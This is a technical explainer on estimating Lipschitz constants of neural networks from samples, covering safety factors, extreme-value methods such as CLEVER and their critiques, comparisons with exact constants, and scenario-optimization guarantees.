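An engineer might accept an estimate that is probably close to the true constant, even if it is a little low. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, calculated how many samples such an estimate needs for a twice-differentiable function whose steepest point lies in the region the samples surround. Measuring the slope at that point from function values requires two samples on opposite sides of it, close to it and nearly in line with the gradient. For an error of order δ in d dimensions, each of the two has to land in a narrow cone whose volume is proportional to δ^(2d−1). Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as many samples in two dimensions and 131,072 times as many in nine. The error also depends on the unknown function's curvature, so the engineer cannot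 use the theorem to decide when to stop sampling.

An engineer can compute a neural network's gradient directly at each sample, so one sample near the steepest point is enough to estimate the maximum slope. In d dimensions, this lowers the exponent in the number of samples needed from 2d − 1 to d, but each halving of the error still takes 512 times as many samples when d is nine.

Better estimators can help only to a limited extent, because estimation requires a minimum number of samples. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proves lower bounds on this number for exact and for noisy data, and gives a least-squares method that matches them for exact data and for Gaussian noise. Many methods in use have weaker guarantees, and Huang notes in the thesis *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (2023) that few earlier methods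 guarantee convergence at all.

Slopes between random pairs of points are especially poor evidence of the constant in high dimensions. Malherbe and Vayatis show that the chance of a random pair's slope exceeding a given fraction of the constant falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. This happens even with a linear function, which is equally steep everywhere. Its slope between two points is its true slope times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining them. In 3,072 dimensions that cosine is typically about 0.02. Even the steepest of the 50 million pairs among 10,000 random points would have only about a tenth of the true slope.

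### Safety factors

Engineers often multiply a sampled constant by a safety factor, such as 2 or 5. A factor of c is enough exactly when the sampled constant is at least 1/c of the true constant. With a margin of 1 and a true constant of 10, the justified radius is 0.1. If the sampled constant is 4, a factor of 2 raises it to 8 and gives a certified radius of 0.125, which is too large. A factor of 5 gives a valid radius of 0.05, but it would shrink the radius to a fifth even if the original estimate had been correct.

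A safety factor can compensate when the samples land close to the steepest point and the slope changes gradually. Malherbe and Vayatis analyse a version that rounds the steepest sampled slope up to the next value on a fixed list. Suppose the list contains the powers of 2 and the true constant is 10. Once one pair of samples has a slope above 8, the estimate rounds up to 16, which is high enough. If a share Γ of random pairs is that steep, the estimate from t samples is high enough with probability at least 1 − (1 − Γ)^(t/2), for even t. With Γ = 1 per cent, 918 samples give 99 per cent confidence. Spacing the listed values further apart acts like a larger safety factor and tends to raise Γ, because a less steep pair is then enough. But Γ depends on the true constant, so the engineer cannot work it out from the samples alone.

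Small corrections can work well on easy functions. Chakrabarty and colleagues reject fixed factors as "provably unreliable" and fit a smooth curve to the observed slopes, with the curve extending a little beyond the largest slope. On five one-dimensional test functions, with at least 100 samples each, their estimates exceeded the true value in every run, by 0.5 to 15 per cent on average. None of these functions had a steep part so small that 100 samples would be likely to miss it.

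No factor is large enough for every function. For the linear function in 3,072 dimensions, multiplying the estimate from pairs by 5 would raise it to only about half the true constant. In the test with the false declaration, Huang and colleagues also applied three published slope estimators to the model error that was flat at every measured point. All three returned 0.000, and an estimate of zero stays zero when multiplied by any factor.

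Choosing a factor therefore means making an assumption about the function, and that assumption needs its own evidence. An engineer might get some from similar networks that are small enough to compute the constant exactly. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the estimated constant as "critical prior knowledge" but suggests estimating it from an existing dataset, so describing it that way does not provide the evidence.

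Huang and colleagues had independent evidence for the valid declarations in their main experiments. They multiplied a base value by 1.5 and then proved, from the equations that define the model error, that the result was at least the steepest slope in the region. The base values alone were up to 0.3 per cent below the proved bounds, so a factor of 1.5 was more than enough, but they needed the proof to know that.

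## How does extreme value theory estimate a Lipschitz constant, and how accurate has it been?

The steepest slope in a sample is usually below the true Lipschitz constant and never above it. One way to estimate the gap is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in random samples. Hydrologists use it to estimate how high a river could rise in a flood worse than any on record.

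G. R. Wood and B. P. Zhang applied extreme value theory to Lipschitz constants in 1996. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* recommends their procedure for existing datasets. The engineer draws a batch of random pairs of points, records the steepest slope between any pair, and repeats this for many batches. The engineer then fits a curve to the recorded maxima and takes the point where the curve ends as the estimate of the constant.

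### The theorem behind the method

Let F(y) be the probability that the gradient norm at a random point is at most y. The largest of n independent samples is at most y with probability F(y)ⁿ. As n grows, the maxima crowd together at the top of the range, so statisticians rescale them to see the shape of their distribution. The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem covers every case in which this works. Suppose there are numbers sₙ > 0 and tₙ for which F(sₙ · y + tₙ)ⁿ approaches a limit G(y) as n grows, and the limit is not concentrated at a single point. Then G belongs to one of three families:

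- Gumbel: exp(−exp(−(y − a)/b)), which has no upper end.
- Fréchet: exp(−((y − a)/b)^(−c)) for y above a, which also has no upper end.
- Reverse Weibull: exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 from a upwards.

The numbers a, b and c set the curve's location, scale and shape. In the reverse Weibull family, a is the endpoint, which no sample can exceed. For gradient norms, that endpoint is the Lipschitz constant L, so an estimate of a is an estimate of L.

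Weng and colleagues, who brought the method to neural networks, argue that because the gradient norm is bounded, the limiting distribution of the rescaled maxima must have a finite endpoint and therefore be the reverse Weibull. Boundedness does not guarantee this in general. For example, if the probability of exceeding y is exp(−y/(1 − y)) for y between 0 and 1, no sample exceeds 1, but the rescaled maxima approach a Gumbel distribution.

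The reverse Weibull needs a stronger condition. The share of the region where the gradient norm is within t of its maximum has to shrink roughly like a power of t, say K · t^c. The probability that all n samples fall short of the maximum by more than t is then

(1 − K · t^c)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n · K · t^c),

which is the reverse Weibull formula with the same c. A large c means that slopes close to the maximum are very rare.

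### The CLEVER algorithm

CLEVER stands for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness". Where Wood and Zhang measured slopes between pairs of points, Weng and colleagues compute gradients directly. For an image x, its predicted class and one rival class, the steps are:

1. Define g as the predicted class's score minus the rival's.
2. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball of radius 5 around x.
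3. Compute the gradient norm of g at each point by backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradients, and keep the largest.
4. Repeat for 500 batches. This takes 512,000 gradients and leaves 500 maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the a, b and c that make the 500 maxima most probable.
6. Report g(x)/a or 5, whichever is smaller.

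The last step is to compute the score m/L, using the fitted endpoint as L and capping the result at the radius of the sampled ball. The engineer repeats the procedure for every rival class and takes the smallest score. On a single graphics card from 2017, one rival class took about 24 minutes for MobileNet, a small photo classifier, and 74 minutes for the larger Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave much the same score.

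In high dimensions, nearly all the samples land far from the image. A digit image has 784 brightness values, and in 784 dimensions the chance that any of the 512,000 points lies within 4.9 of the image is only about 7 per cent. The scores for digits are mostly between 1 and 2, and the ball of radius 2 around the image takes up about 10⁻³¹² of the sampled ball's volume. CLEVER in effect estimates the safety of that small ball from gradients measured almost 5 away from the image. It would miss a steep patch close to the image unless the same steepness also appeared further out.

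### A worked example

Take a function of 20 inputs on a ball of radius 1. Its gradient norm is 10 at the centre and 10 − 6s² at distance s from it, so the true constant is 10. The norm is within t of 10 inside a ball of radius √(t/6), which fills (t/6)¹⁰ of the volume. The shape parameter c is therefore 10. With 1,024 samples, the probability that a whole batch falls short of 10 by more than t is

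(1 − (t/6)¹⁰)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ exp(−(t/3)¹⁰).

This is a reverse Weibull curve with a = 10, b = 3 and c = 10. Half the batch maxima are below 7.1 and a tenth are above 7.6. The largest of all 512,000 gradient norms is typically about 8.5. With a margin of 1, using 8.5 as the constant gives a radius of 0.118, but the true constant of 10 justifies only 0.1. The remaining 1.5 has to be estimated from the shape of the fitted curve.

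This is a favourable case, because the maxima follow the fitted family almost exactly. Even so, the standard formulas for maximum likelihood give the fitted endpoint a standard error of about 0.8, so estimates of 9.2 or 10.8 would be unsurprising. Roughly half of all estimates would be below 10 and give a radius that is too large. An engineer can allow for this error by using the upper end of a confidence interval for the endpoint, as Knuth and colleagues later did for robot controllers.

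More inputs make the extrapolation much harder. If the same function has 784 inputs, c rises to 392. The batch maxima then cluster around 4.1, and the largest of 512,000 samples is only about 4.2. A reverse Weibull curve with such a large c is almost identical to a Gumbel curve, which has no endpoint, so 500 batch maxima are too few to distinguish a true constant of 10 from one of 100.

### Does a good fit confirm the endpoint?

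Weng and colleagues checked their fits with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the observed distribution. On ten of their eleven networks, at least 98 per cent of the fits passed at the 5 per cent significance level. They concluded that the reverse Weibull describes gradient norms well and that its endpoint is a good estimate of the constant.

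The pass rate is suspiciously high. A properly calibrated test would reject 5 per cent of samples even if the curve were right, but on many of the networks this test rejected none. Its usual threshold is valid only if the curve is chosen before seeing the data. Weng and colleagues fitted all three of the curve's parameters to the same 500 maxima they then tested. This brings the curve closer to the data, so the test rejects too few samples.

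A strict test would still reveal little about the endpoint. In the example with 20 inputs, a suitably chosen Gumbel curve stays within about 2 percentage points of the true distribution everywhere. With 500 maxima, the usual threshold rejects a curve only if the gap exceeds about 6 points. The same data would therefore usually pass the test both as a reverse Weibull with an endpoint of 10 and as a Gumbel, which has no endpoint.

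The theorem also holds only in the limit of large batches, and batches of 1,024 samples may be far from that limit. Suppose the gradient norm varies smoothly up to 5 over almost the whole ball but reaches 50 in one billionth of it. There is a 99.95 per cent chance that all 512,000 samples miss the steep part. If they do, the maxima follow a curve that ends near 5, and they can fit it perfectly. Each batch would need billions of samples to begin to show the true endpoint.

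### ReLU networks and small shape parameters

For networks with ReLU activations, the theorem's conditions fail outright. Weng and colleagues themselves prove that with one hidden layer of U neurons and d inputs, the gradient norm takes at most

C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

different values, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of U. With three neurons and two inputs there are at most seven. Deeper ReLU networks also have a finite number of values, one for each pattern of on and off neurons.

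When the largest gradient norm occurs over a positive share of the region, a big enough batch almost always contains it. Nearly all the batch maxima then equal the true constant, and their limiting distribution is a single point, a case the theorem excludes. The plain maximum is already correct here, so extrapolating can only overshoot. Large networks have so many linear pieces that batches of 1,024 are far too small to reach this limit, and their maxima look like draws from a smooth distribution. The reverse Weibull may fit those maxima well, but the theorem gives no reason to believe that its endpoint is the Lipschitz constant.

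The fitting step also has problems when c is small, which happens when slopes close to the maximum are common. If c is below 1, the reverse Weibull density rises without limit at the endpoint. Placing the endpoint at the largest observed maximum then makes the likelihood infinite, but this estimate does not extrapolate beyond the data. Because c is fitted, this can happen with any data, so software has to search for a finite local maximum of the likelihood instead. If the true c is between 1 and 2, an estimate exists, but the usual formulas for its standard error do not apply.

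### CLEVER scores against a known attack

An attack can refute a score without anyone knowing the true constant. If it finds a misclassified image at distance 0.5 from the original, any certified radius above 0.5 is false. Weng and colleagues compared their scores with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that turns the prediction into a chosen target class. The table gives the share of images for which the CLEVER score was larger than the distance at which the attack succeeded, using Euclidean distance and 100 images per network:

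| Network | Least likely class as target | Random target | Runner-up as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |

Weng and colleagues note that the excess was usually small. Still, each of these scores would be a false certificate if used as a certified radius. The true number of such scores may be higher, because the attack does not always find the nearest misclassified image.

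They also measured distance by the largest change to any single brightness value. By this measure, no score on these three networks exceeded the attack's distance, but the scores averaged only between 0.001 and 0.003 on a scale where the full brightness range is 1. One step of brightness in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004, so a radius that small does not reach even the nearest altered image.

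On some smaller networks, even the average Euclidean score was above the average attack distance. This happened in five of the 33 combinations of network and target. The worst case was a classifier for small colour photos with the runner-up class as target, where the average score was 0.599 and the average attack distance was 0.262.

Three of the five cases involved a digit classifier with bounded ReLU, an activation function that goes flat above a cap. Its designers intended it as a defence against adversarial examples. With the least likely class as target, the average score rose from 1.26 for the ordinary network to 3.31 for the defended one, but the attack distance fell slightly, from 2.38 to 2.35. A neuron's slope is zero once it reaches its cap, so random samples may have landed mostly in flat regions while the attack avoided them.

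Wood and Zhang's original method did far worse. Weng and colleagues ran it on the eight smaller networks, and its average radius was above the average attack distance in all 24 combinations. For one digit classifier, the method gave a radius of 9.9 when the attack succeeded at a distance of 2.4, and Weng and colleagues cut that radius to 5. Wood and Zhang had designed the method for functions of one variable. In hundreds of dimensions, the slopes between random pairs of points are far below the Lipschitz constant, and so is the fitted endpoint.

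### Goodfellow's staircase

The bounded ReLU result is probably a mild case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless as a guide to its weaknesses. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed an extreme case. Take any undefended network g and put a rounding step in front of it:

f(x) = g(h(x)), with h(x) = ceil(k · x)/k.

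Here "ceil" rounds up to the next whole number. With k = 255, h rounds each brightness value to one of the levels that digital images already use, so the network works as before and has practically the same adversarial examples. But h is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient of f is zero at every random sample. CLEVER therefore treats the function as constant and returns the highest possible score, which is 5 with the usual settings.

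CLEVER is meant for functions with a Lipschitz constant, and a function with jumps has none. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramps fill a share δ of each step, their slope is 1/δ, so a Lipschitz constant exists. Suppose δ is 10⁻¹¹ and the image has 784 values, each with its own staircase. The slope on the ramps is then 100 billion, but the chance that any of the 512,000 samples lands on a ramp is about 0.4 per cent.

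Goodfellow's other argument concerns computer arithmetic. A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so every function it computes is either constant or changes in jumps, and those that jump don't strictly satisfy CLEVER's assumptions. This objection applies equally to certificates with a proved constant, which rounding error can also break, as happened with Murray's digit classifier. A more specific danger is that an S-shaped activation can become so flat that the computer rounds its slope to zero, which raises the score without warning the user. Goodfellow's general objection is that CLEVER estimates a bound without proving that it holds.

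### The reply and second-order CLEVER

CLEVER's designers replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which handles the staircase with a technique that attackers use against such defences. The technique runs the rounding step normally when computing the network's output but treats it as if it changed nothing when computing gradients. The gradients then come from g, so the score reflects g's sensitivity.

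Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer photo classifier, using two transformations that hide gradients. One cut each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. The scores were 19 to 28 per cent lower than those of the untransformed network. They take this as evidence that the transformations no longer inflate the score, and conclude that their results "remedy the concerns" Goodfellow raised.

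The technique works if the evaluator knows about the rounding step. Goodfellow had already conceded that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates when the user knows what hides the gradient and can remove it. Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER is for designers who know the network fully, and that it gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails". In the version with ramps, backpropagation does not fail. It correctly returns a gradient of zero at almost every point, so nothing shows that the ramps should be bypassed. A designer who created a similar effect by accident would not know to look for it. Weng and colleagues also point out that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids flattening in the final layer, but this does not help with neurons that flatten inside the network.

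Ignoring the rounding step also means that the score describes only g, not the whole system. Cutting a colour value to 3 bits rounds it down to a multiple of 32, so 31 becomes 0 while 32 stays at 32. If an attacker raises 64 values from 31 to 32, the image barely changes, but rounding makes the change 32 times as large. Even an exact Lipschitz constant for g would therefore not give a valid certified radius for the whole system.

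The reply also introduces second-order CLEVER, which calculates the radius from the margin and gradient at x and the curvature M. The margin and gradient are exact, but M is the largest curvature in the ball, so Weng and colleagues estimate it by sampling, as they did L. They compute the curvature at each sampled point by power iteration, which approaches the right value from below, and then fit a reverse Weibull curve to the batch maxima. The method also needs a network whose slope changes smoothly, which excludes ReLU networks.

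They compared the two versions on a photo classifier with tanh activations. The average scores were close:

| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.310 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.264 |
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.101 |

Weng and colleagues interpret the closeness of the two scores as agreement. This agreement is weak evidence that either score is a valid lower bound, because both rely on random points in the same ball and would miss the same narrow steep region. The average scores are well below the attack distances, but an attack distance is only an upper limit on the true safe radius, so a score below it could still exceed that radius.

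### Comparisons with exact constants

Exact constants give a more direct test, though only for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, computed them with LipMIP, their mixed-integer programming method, which searches the possible on and off patterns of the neurons. They ran CLEVER with its usual 512,000 gradients and compared it with the plain maximum of 1,000 random gradient norms. Every network had two or three hidden layers of at most 30 neurons each. The figures are average errors relative to the exact constant, and a minus sign means that the estimate was too low:

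| Network | Region | Plain maximum | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 1s against 7s | each pixel changes by up to 0.1 | −42% | −37% |
| Digit classifier, 1s against 7s | pixel changes add up to at most 0.1 | −44% | −38% |
| Digit classifier, 1s against 7s | pixel changes add up to at most 0.2 | −35% | −27% |
| Random weights, 16 inputs | all inputs between 0 and 1 | −30% | −13% |
| Trained on synthetic data, 10 inputs | all inputs between 0 and 1 | −33% | +28% |

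On the digit classifiers, using 512 times as many gradients and fitting the curve together reduced the error by only 5 to 8 percentage points. A constant that is 37 per cent too low makes the radius m/L 59 per cent too large. On the synthetic data, CLEVER's estimates of the constant were too high on average, which is the safer error because it makes the radius too small. No sampled gradient norm can exceed the true constant, so the fit must have produced the excess.

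No single correction factor works for every network, because the estimates are too low for some kinds of network and too high for others. Multiplying them by 1.6 would roughly cancel the average error on the first digit test, though individual networks would still vary around that average. On the synthetic networks, the same factor would produce estimates twice the true constant. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the absolute errors of the estimators they compared grew during training, so testing an estimator on an untrained network may make it look more accurate than it would be after training.

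They also proved that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a fixed factor of the true constant for every ReLU network. The unavoidable error factor grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Like the NP-hardness result, this theorem concerns only worst-case networks.

In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) checked CLEVER against bounds that also account for rounding error. Their method encloses every number in an interval sure to contain the true value, and splits the region into smaller boxes until the upper and lower bounds on the constant agree. Each split halves a box along every input, so the method suits networks with about ten inputs or fewer.

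Their main comparison used networks with a single input, trained to fit eleven data points. CLEVER's average error was about −1 per cent. But for one network with 3,000 neurons, measured repeatedly during training, the estimate jumped to about 127 at one stage, when the validated constant was 2.4456. At every other stage the estimate was below 4. Again, no sampled slope can have been anywhere near 127, so the error must have come from the fit or the arithmetic. The resulting radius is 52 times smaller than necessary, which is safe but useless. Zhou and colleagues point out that without the validated constant, nobody could have known whether the network had really become so steep.

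The low average error is weak evidence of accuracy on larger networks, because half a million samples cover the range of a single input very densely. Zhou and colleagues also report an error of almost zero on a digit classifier with 784 inputs, but each pixel could change by only 0.001 in that test. Their bounds imply that the slope was the same throughout the region, so any single sample would have given the right answer.

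Another test used a tiny region where two neurons of a small random network switch on or off. CLEVER's estimate was 13 per cent too low. LipMIP is exact in theory, but rounding errors made its result 87 per cent too low, so a proved method can also give a wrong constant when a computer runs it. The problem disappeared in larger regions, and on the digit classifier LipMIP's error was negligible.

### Recent tests and uses

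Recent research has focused more on sampling than on the extreme value fit. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, estimate the constant as the largest sampled gradient norm, without extrapolating. Their algorithm divides the region into parts and takes more samples where the steepest slope found so far is high or the slopes vary widely. With the same number of samples, it came closer to the true constant than uniform sampling did. On small untrained networks, estimates from 50,000 samples stayed close to the exact values.

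Nazarov and colleagues make clear that the result is still a lower bound on the constant, and they could check it only where exact values were available. Within a 60-second limit, LipMIP could handle three hidden layers of 64 neurons, while their method could handle eleven. For one larger digit classifier, the upper bound from LipSDP was 356 per cent above their estimate. They attribute the gap to LipSDP, but there is no exact value for that network, so some of the gap may come from sampled slopes that are too low. The adaptive algorithm also cannot simply be combined with an extreme value fit, because the theorem requires independent samples from one fixed distribution.

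Researchers now use CLEVER mainly as a score to compare networks or images. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses it as one of several robustness measures, sampling 100 points per image in a ball of radius 0.1. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) adapts it into Quad-CLEVER, which predicts how much computation an attack will need to make an object detector miss a person. The paper explicitly does not present the result as a certified radius. Other researchers have used extreme value theory to forecast rare failures of language models.

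A score that is consistently too high can still be useful for these purposes if it ranks cases correctly, but it did not do so for the bounded ReLU network, for example. In their 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues describe extreme value methods as scalable and often tight, but without formal certificates. The measured errors support the point about certificates more firmly than the claim that the methods are scalable and often tight, since the estimates were close mainly where there were few inputs or the slope hardly varied.

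## What does scenario optimization guarantee?

Scenario optimization uses random samples to bound how often failures occur, rather than to estimate the worst case, as extreme value methods are meant to do. This gives a statistical guarantee that doesn't require an estimate of a Lipschitz constant.

### From every case to a random sample

Engineers often need the best design that meets a requirement in every possible case, such as every load on a bridge or every input to a network. There are usually infinitely many cases, so they cannot check them all. In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2004) proposed drawing N cases at random, imposing the requirement on only those cases, and solving the resulting problem, which is much easier.

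The solution satisfies all N sampled cases but may fail in others. The guarantee is therefore that, with confidence 1 − β, the violation probability is at most ε.

The method's main theory covers convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Let d be the number of decision variables, which are the numbers the engineer can adjust. Calafiore and Campi proved that the violation probability is at most d/(N + 1) on average. With one variable, ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, their result requires about a billion samples. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, later proved a much stronger bound:

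P(violation probability > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. To use the theorem, the engineer picks ε and β and increases N until this probability is at most β.

For example, we can fit the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains 1,650 random points in the plane. The strip has three variables: its slope, height and width. The theorem gives 99.999 per cent confidence that the strip contains at least 99 per cent of the distribution the points came from.

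### Why a few samples settle the solution

Only a few of the samples determine the solution. In the strip example, three points touch the edges, and removing any of the other 1,647 leaves the strip unchanged. A sample whose removal changes the solution is called a support constraint, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. The solution satisfies the remaining samples without depending on them, so they work like a test set.

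This leads to a bound if there are always exactly d support constraints. Any d samples determine a solution with some violation probability α. These samples support the full solution only if their solution also satisfies the constraints from the other N − d samples, which has probability (1 − α)^(N−d). If α is above ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^(N−d). Summing over all C(N, d) ways to choose the d samples gives an earlier bound, C(N, d) · (1 − ε)^(N−d). For the strip, this bound is 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

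Campi and Garatti improved on this by working out how α is distributed. Exactly one group of d samples supports the solution, so the groups' probabilities must add up to 1, whatever the sample size. The only distribution that satisfies this for every sample size is the one where the probability that α is at most a equals aᵈ. Averaging over that distribution gives the coin-tossing formula exactly. A problem with fewer support constraints does at least as well.

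### The one-variable case

With a single variable, the sum reduces to its first term, and the condition becomes

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β.

This case also has a direct proof. Suppose an engineer wants a limit that some measured quantity rarely exceeds, and uses the largest of N random measurements. Let q be the level that the quantity exceeds with probability ε. The engineer's limit is below q only if all N measurements are, and the probability of that is (1 − ε)^N. Solving for N gives

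N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, N must be at least 13,809. Lowering β a millionfold, to 10⁻¹², only doubles the number of samples, whereas lowering ε tenfold, to 0.0001, multiplies it by ten. With ε = 0, the left-hand side is 1 for every N, so no number of samples extends the guarantee to every case.

Additional variables raise the cost moderately. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, one variable needs 1,146 samples and ten variables need 2,942.

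For gradient norms, the formula bounds only the share of a region where the norm exceeds the sampled maximum, so a certified radius based on that maximum is still conditional. Sampling the margin itself is better because it directly bounds the share of the region that the network misclassifies.

### What the theorem assumes

The samples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Consecutive frames of a video would not qualify, because each closely resembles the last. Calafiore and Campi point out that this distribution both produces the samples and defines the share of cases that may fail. The engineer doesn't need to know the distribution, but the bound applies only to it.

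The theorem does not require the system to be continuous, and it uses no Lipschitz constant. The number of samples needed also does not depend on the number of inputs. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 inputs, 13,809 samples are enough, while the grid in the earlier example needed 10³⁰⁷² points. So few samples are enough only because the theorem allows failures on 0.1 per cent of the distribution.

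The guarantee limits how often a solution fails but not how badly, as an example from Calafiore and Campi shows. The goal is to find the smallest x that meets a requirement in every case. The requirement is x ≥ 1,000,000 in one case out of a million and x ≥ 0 in all others, so the correct answer is 1,000,000. With 13,809 samples, there is a 98.6 per cent chance that none of them is the rare case, and the method then returns 0. This solution has a violation probability of one in a million, far below the guaranteed limit of 0.001, but it is 1,000,000 too low.

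### Discarding samples

A single extreme sample can make the solution very conservative. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, allow the engineer to discard k of the N samples by any rule, including one that looks at the results, as long as the final solution violates every discarded sample. The condition becomes

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k + d − 1.

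The factor in front accounts for the freedom to choose which samples to discard. It equals 1 when there is only one variable, because the best choice is to drop the k most extreme samples. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, discarding one sample raises the required number of samples from 13,809 to about 16,700, and discarding ten raises it to about 34,400.

Campi and Garatti tested this on 2,000 points, using a strip around a cubic curve, which has five variables:

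| Points discarded | Width of strip | Guaranteed limit on the share outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 30 | 3.46 | 5.1% |
| 60 | 2.54 | 7.5% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

Discarding 90 points leaves 4.5 per cent of the sample outside the strip, but the guarantee allows for about twice that share. An engineer who compares several values of k before choosing one must add up their β values. Here, each of the ten values of k had a β of 10⁻¹⁰, so the confidence for the whole table was still 1 − 10⁻⁹.

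### Non-convex problems

In a non-convex problem, every sample may be a support constraint, even if there are few variables. The theorem then fails because no samples are left to serve as a test set. It therefore cannot certify the training of a neural network, which is non-convex and has a huge number of variables.

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, calculate ε after solving the problem. They look for a small subset of the samples that gives the same solution as the full set, and the size of that subset determines ε. With 1,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁶, a subset of 6 gives a violation probability of at most 5.4 per cent, and a subset of 11 gives at most 7.7 per cent. Engineers therefore can't calculate in advance how many samples they need to reach a target ε. Finding a small subset can also require solving the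 problem again for each sample.

Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, proved that a tighter formula previously established mainly for convex problems also holds for non-convex ones. For a subset of six scenarios, it lowers the bound from 5.4 to about 3.1 per cent. The bound for a convex problem with six variables would be about 2.5 per cent.

When samples are easy to get, a simpler option is to fix the design and then test it on a fresh batch, as Calafiore and Campi also suggest. If 13,809 new samples all pass, the violation probability is at most 0.001 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, however the engineer arrived at the design.

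### Certifying a network's outputs

Most applications to neural networks avoid the non-convexity by keeping the trained network fixed and fitting only a few numbers that describe its outputs. The problem then has to be convex only in those numbers.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, fit a region that contains most of a network's outputs when its inputs vary at random. If the region lies entirely within the safe outputs, the network is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. They use a simpler but looser formula for the sample size:

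N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

Anderson and Sojoudi's main example is a small ReLU network with random weights, five inputs and two outputs. The region is an ellipse with three variables, two for its centre and one for its size. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 291 samples, although the exact theorem needs only 159. The fitted ellipse lay well inside the safe region. However, they based the ellipse's shape on the same 291 outputs, and the theorem requires a shape chosen independently of them. Basing the shape on a separate batch of samples would fix this.

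A second example shows that the tightest region is not always the most useful one. The network's outputs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and an output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5. Every output is safe, but the smallest disc around the triangle includes points whose second coordinate is as low as −1, so it cannot prove this. Anderson and Sojoudi instead looked for a disc that was both small and far from the unsafe region, and the disc they found certified the network.

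*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kalagarla et al., 2024) reduces the problem to one variable. Its toolbox measures each sampled output's signed distance from the safe set, which is negative inside the set and positive outside. The solution, θ, is the largest of these distances. If θ is negative or zero, the safe set contains enough of the distribution. If θ is positive, the set will contain enough once it is expanded by θ.

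One test of the toolbox used a network whose inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no average. The safe set was a disc of radius 20,000, and the goal was to show with 99.9 per cent confidence that it contained 99.9 per cent of the outputs. The scenario method used 12,510 samples, though the exact one-variable formula requires only 6,905. The toolbox's alternative, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, used 3,800,452 because it estimates the whole distribution of distances to within 0.1 percentage points.

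Both methods confirmed the disc, and both could then shrink it. The scenario method reduced the radius to about 16,200, set by the most extreme of its 12,510 outputs. The alternative reduced it to about 770, the radius that contained 99.9 per cent of its sampled outputs, but with an error of up to 0.1 percentage points, the true share could be as low as 99.8 per cent. Discarding the most extreme outputs would have avoided both the large radius and the weaker guarantee. With 3.8 million samples, the scenario theorem still guarantees 99.9 per cent when up to about 3,600 outputs lie outside the disc, and the resulting disc would be only slightly larger than the one of radius 770.

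### Neural reachable tubes

For a robot or a vehicle, the uncertain case is often its starting state. From some states, a collision will follow whatever the controller does. Engineers call the set of these states a backward reachable tube. They can compute it from a value function, which gives the smallest clearance along the best possible path from each state. A positive value means the state is safe. The standard computation uses a grid of states and becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions, so the tool DeepReach trains a neural network to approximate the value function.

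The network sometimes gives a positive value to an unsafe state. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every learned value and treating a state as safe only if its value remains positive. In their earlier method, the amount subtracted had to be large enough to exclude every sampled state that failed, so a single badly misjudged state could also exclude a large region of safe ones.

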